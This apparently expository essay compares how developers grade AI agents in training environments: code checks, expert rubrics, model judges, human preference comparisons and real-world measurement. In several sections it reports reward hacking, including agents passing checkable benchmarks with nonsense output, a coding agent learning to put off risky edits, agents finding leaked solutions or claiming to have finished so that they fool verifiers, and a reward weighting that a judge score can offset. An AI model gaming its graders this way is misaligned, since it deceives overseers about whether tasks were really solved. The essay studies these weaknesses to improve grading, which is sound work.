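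*The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026), a guide to building environments, gives the rule "Verifiable beats judgeable." Lee argues that code is faster, cheaper and more consistent than a model judge, so developers should use a judge only when they have no other option. If a task has a known right answer, Lee recommends matching the answer or running code. Otherwise, the developer can choose a judge, a checklist or pairwise comparisons. Lee also warns that models learn to score well on a fixed rubric instead of solving the problem.

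Anthropic similarly recommends evaluating agents with code where possible, with a model where necessary or where the task needs flexibility, and with people to check the results. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate computers, goes further and requires every training attempt to end in a signal that code can verify. As in CUA-GYM, the code must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a finished example. A separate stage then tests whether the code follows the instruction or only matches the example.

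The strongest objection is that this preference affects which tasks developers write. Mehta and colleagues at Surge give the example of IFEval, a widely used benchmark of how well models follow instructions. It has 25 types of constraint that code can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters. A model can pass by writing nonsense that avoids commas and the letter "c". They conclude that the benchmark's designers gave up validity to make it checkable. Lee concedes that an agent trained only on tasks with known answers never learns to reason under ambiguity.

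The IFEval example is a good argument against checking the form of an answer, but a weaker one against checking results. In the refund task, the payments table records what the agent did, regardless of how the agent words its message.

### Rubrics written by experts

Brendan Foody of Mercor says in a talk for Sequoia Capital that in most fields only people can measure work at the limit of what models can do. He compares a model judging its own slide deck to a person grading their own homework. To write a good rubric for the deck, an expert must know perhaps ten good ways to make it and dozens of possible mistakes. Foody says a model writing criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, which is too much noise for training. This fits the earlier finding that models' rubrics missed many of the experts' criteria.

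Foody makes exceptions for mathematics and some coding tasks. He also exempts cybersecurity, where one agent can attack a system while another defends it, and cases where a weaker model learns from tasks that a stronger one wrote.

He also reports that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of computing, and that its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Like Surge's experiments, this result shows that a model can learn from such tasks, but not that another grader would have worked less well.

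Will Brown of Prime Intellect takes a similar view in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. He says that in many cases "the paradigm that's emerging" is a list of yes-or-no questions for a model judge. He argues that developers need people who know what a good job looks like, because they build environments for work that models can't yet do well. But in his cybersecurity example, software grades the state the agent leaves behind.

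One reply is that even an expert's rubric depends on the judge that applies it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy judge produces a noisy reward and that training efficiently finds and exploits the noise, which is partly why they test every criterion on the judge.

Another reply is that experts may not need to write the rubrics themselves. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used human preferences between reports to train a model that writes a rubric for each question. An agent trained with these rubrics wrote better research reports than agents trained with GPT-5's rubrics or with general rubrics that people had defined. This only partly answers Foody, because training the model still relied on human judgment, and nobody compared its rubrics with ones that experts had written for each question.

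### Comparisons as a source of taste

Labelbox's *Environments for post-training, at scale* advertises human comparisons of agents' trajectories under the heading "Teaching models taste". It refers to the writer Robert Pirsig's idea that people can recognize Quality before they can fully define it. Labelbox says the comparisons help a model learn what makes a long piece of work good as well as technically correct.

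The company offers comparisons to supplement other graders. On the same page, it advertises both graders built with experts and code that checks the results of security exercises. It also reports that training on Labelbox's science and engineering data raised a model's success rate on held-out tasks from 5.2% to 21.5%, but it doesn't connect this gain to comparisons.

Critics object to the reward model that a developer has to train on people's choices. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes such models as potentially subjective, expensive and prone to reward hacking. It favors fixed rules but adds that the model being trained can exploit loopholes in those too.

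Developers can also use people's choices between attempts without training on them directly. Foody uses them to test whether a grader ranks attempts correctly, and the research-report project used them to improve rubrics. If people can explain why they preferred one attempt, developers can turn their reasons into criteria. The case for training directly on people's choices is therefore strongest where people agree about which attempt is better but can't explain why.

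### Results measured in the world

Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Striker Venture Partners, rejects the assumption behind most of this market in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, an invited talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. He argues that environment start-ups all sell human feedback inside a simulator. He considers the environments people create "gameable by construction" because people "form opinions, not measurements". He expects the lasting signal to come from the real world. His examples are Periodic Labs, which uses experiments to verify its rewards for discovering materials, and Skild, whose robots learn from real-world feedback.

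A person still has to decide what to measure and reward, even when a measurement can show that something happened. Rewards based on real results can still be gamed. Cursor's coding agent, whose rewards came from real users, learned to put off risky edits.

Much office work also can't be measured quickly. An experiment can test whether a new material has a certain property, but the consequences of a bad contract review may take years to appear, and they depend on many other things. Zhan's argument is therefore more convincing for materials science and robotics than for law or customer support.

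### What Epoch AI's interviewees said

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from another nine. They don't name the 18 or count how many held each view, so the article shows what concerned people in the industry but not how common each concern was.

The interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first. One said the quality that "matters most" is soundness, meaning that a high reward shows the task was solved. Another warned that an agent might look up a solution, or find the fix in a later version of the code that the developer had left in the environment. A founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of work. Barber and Denain add that preventing reward hacking was still a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

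A researcher at a smaller AI laboratory raised a different problem with unit tests, which is that some of the solutions that pass them make better engineering trade-offs than others. Even tests that were completely secure against cheating would not distinguish good design from poor design. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working code for similar reasons.

Some developers avoid the problem by not scoring attempts during training. One interviewee said that supervised fine-tuning needs only a good attempt for the model to imitate, which helps when good attempts are easier to produce than a reliable grader. A founder said that laboratories trailing the leaders tend to be more interested in this approach, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

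### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have published advice for other developers about graders, but it doesn't describe how the companies train their own models.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells customers to choose tasks on which experts working independently reach the same answer. The model must already succeed sometimes, and it should not be able to earn a high reward by guessing. In the guide's main example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. Code checks the label, GPT-4o scores the explanation, and each counts for half of the reward.

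One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention this, so the right label is "needs review". Using the guide's sample scores for explanations, the rewards would be:

| Label | Explanation | Code | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | States what the policy covers and what it leaves out | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| needs review | Says only that encryption protects all data | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
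| yes | Claims that the company encrypts data in transit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A model that chose among the three labels at random would earn the code-graded half of the reward a third of the time, so the example doesn't fully follow the guide's advice about guessing. OpenAI is winding down the service and no longer accepts new users.

Makers of open-weight models have published more about their own training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases for work that is easy to verify. For other work, it uses rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about an attempt before scoring it. These replace conventional reward models, which need many human annotations and return only a number. The model being trained also serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other work.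 DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

These graders affect DeepSeek's final model only indirectly. The company first trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. The final model then produces its own responses and learns to match the specialists' predictions on them. This step replaced the reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek used for its previous model.

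Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, adds judges to tasks that rules already grade. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions, alongside generative reward models that assess qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance, including in the work of coding and search agents. Moonshot uses several rubrics to make reward hacking harder. The rules can also give partial credit. For example, when the model counts objects in an image, its reward depends on how far its answer is from the right number. Moonshot has since published *Kimi K3* (2026), so its current methods may differ.

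*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) relies much more on a judge. It describes a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent, so the model is learning to simulate an environment, not to work in one. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Some tasks also have code that passes or fails the prediction. The developers put both scores on a scale that goes up to 25 and combine them at a ratio of nine to one. If this ratio is a weighted average, the reward is:

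```
reward = 0.9 × (5 × average judge score) + 0.1 × (25 if the code passes, otherwise 0)
```

The developers describe the code check as an "objective anchor" that reduces reward hacking. But passing it adds only 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average score by one adds 4.5. A model could make up for failing the check by gaining a little over half a point in the judge's average score, which a hard gate would prevent.

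### Different tasks and different errors

Developers disagree much less when they discuss the same task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) calls long agent tasks "semi-verifiable" because code can check some requirements while others need judgment. The refund task has both kinds of requirement. Lee's rule would have code check the payment, and Foody says a verifier can be a rubric or a unit test. Neither would use code to decide whether the message was polite.

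Surge and Lee disagree about how to check facts that appear in ordinary writing, such as the date in the refund message. Surge would put the right date in a criterion and have a judge compare the message with it. Lee would prefer code, which is more consistent but may reject a correct date in an unexpected format. A developer can find out which works better by grading a few hundred messages both ways and having a person check the ones where the grades differ.

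Developers also worry about different errors. Barber and Denain's interviewees were mainly concerned about false passes. Surge shares that concern but blames checks that test too little. Lee worries more about agents learning to satisfy a rubric. Several of Anthropic's examples are false fails. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, where one grader expected 96.124991… and rejected "96.12". Some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and ran the model in less restrictive software, so the grader accounts for only part of the increase.

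Developers sometimes can't tell whether a grader's verdict is wrong until they decide whose interests the grader should protect. In a τ²-Bench flight-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test. Anthropic thinks the model had found a better solution for the user, but an airline might not want to train its customer service agent to look for loopholes.

### How good judges will become

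The case for code depends partly on judges being unreliable, and judges have improved. In the banking test by Dücker and colleagues, the best verifier agreed with the experts' labels almost as closely as two bankers agreed with each other. If judges keep improving, consistency and cost will become more important reasons than accuracy to prefer code.

Foody and DeepSeek seem to disagree about whether a model can grade its own work. Foody says a model has great difficulty reliably finding its own mistakes, while DeepSeek trains its model to judge as well as to act. But Foody objects most strongly to having the model write the criteria, and DeepSeek gives its judge rubric-guided data. A model might correctly apply a criterion it would never have thought of.

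As judges improve, agents may also get better at misleading them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* presents SAURON, a verifier that bases its verdicts on claims it has checked against both the final state and the record of the attempt. This makes it harder for an agent to pass just by saying it has finished. It wouldn't help if the rubric leaves out a requirement, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such omissions caused harm even with a strong judge.

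### Commercial interests

Most of these speakers sell what they recommend. Surge sells expert rubrics, and Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. Labelbox advertises a network of more than four million knowledge workers. Prime Intellect provides a platform for sharing environments and training models in them. Zhan invests in start-ups, and it's unclear from the abstract of his talk whether his firm has a stake in Periodic Labs or Skild.

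A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's commercial interest, though having such an interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Foody names fields where customers may not need his experts to write verifiers. Surge admits that models can learn in training to exploit the judges its rubrics depend on, and Anthropic describes broken tests that made its own evaluations misleading. The DeepSeek and Moonshot reports are also useful evidence on this question because both companies mainly make models, not training data, though the reports help promote those models.

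### What evidence could settle

A direct experiment could show which grader produces the best agent for a given kind of work. Researchers would train three copies of a model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. One would learn from programmatic checks, one from expert rubrics and one from a reward model based on human comparisons. Experts would then compare the agents' work on new tasks without knowing which agent produced it.

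At Foody's figure of $500,000 per run, computing for three runs would cost about $1.5 million. Comparing each agent with the other two would take 1,155 pairs, based on the sample of 385 per comparison that Choubey and colleagues calculated. At GDPval's price of $86 per review, that would add about $100,000. Writing the tasks, rubrics and checks and collecting the training comparisons would add to the cost, and the researchers would need to repeat the runs to rule out chance, but a large laboratory could still afford it.

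Some companies may already have part of the answer. Brown says people who build environments use small and medium-sized training runs to find flaws in them, because an agent will exploit weaknesses that nobody had noticed. If these companies published results from the same tasks with different graders, outsiders could compare the methods. But Barber and Denain describe a largely closed market, and they say laboratories build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities secret.

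Outsiders would also need to see the graders. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that reviewers often can't audit the reward function. It distinguishes between accurately recording what an agent did and checking the agent's work against sound evidence. Even with a perfect record of an attempt, a grader that relies on an old copy of a web page can reward an outdated fact.

Researchers can test forecasts about judges by measuring each new judge on work by the newest agents. The test should include agents trained against that judge, since a judge that is accurate on ordinary attempts may be less accurate on theirs. If the best judges' error rates on these agents' work stay low over several generations of models, the unreliability of judges will be a weaker reason to use code instead.

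Developers can't determine by experiment how many good attempts they should reject to avoid one false pass. A bank training an agent to make payments may accept many false fails, while a company training one to suggest slogans may prefer to let some bad suggestions through. Improving the grader also won't settle whose taste an agent should learn when experts still disagree after seeing the same work and discussing their reasons.
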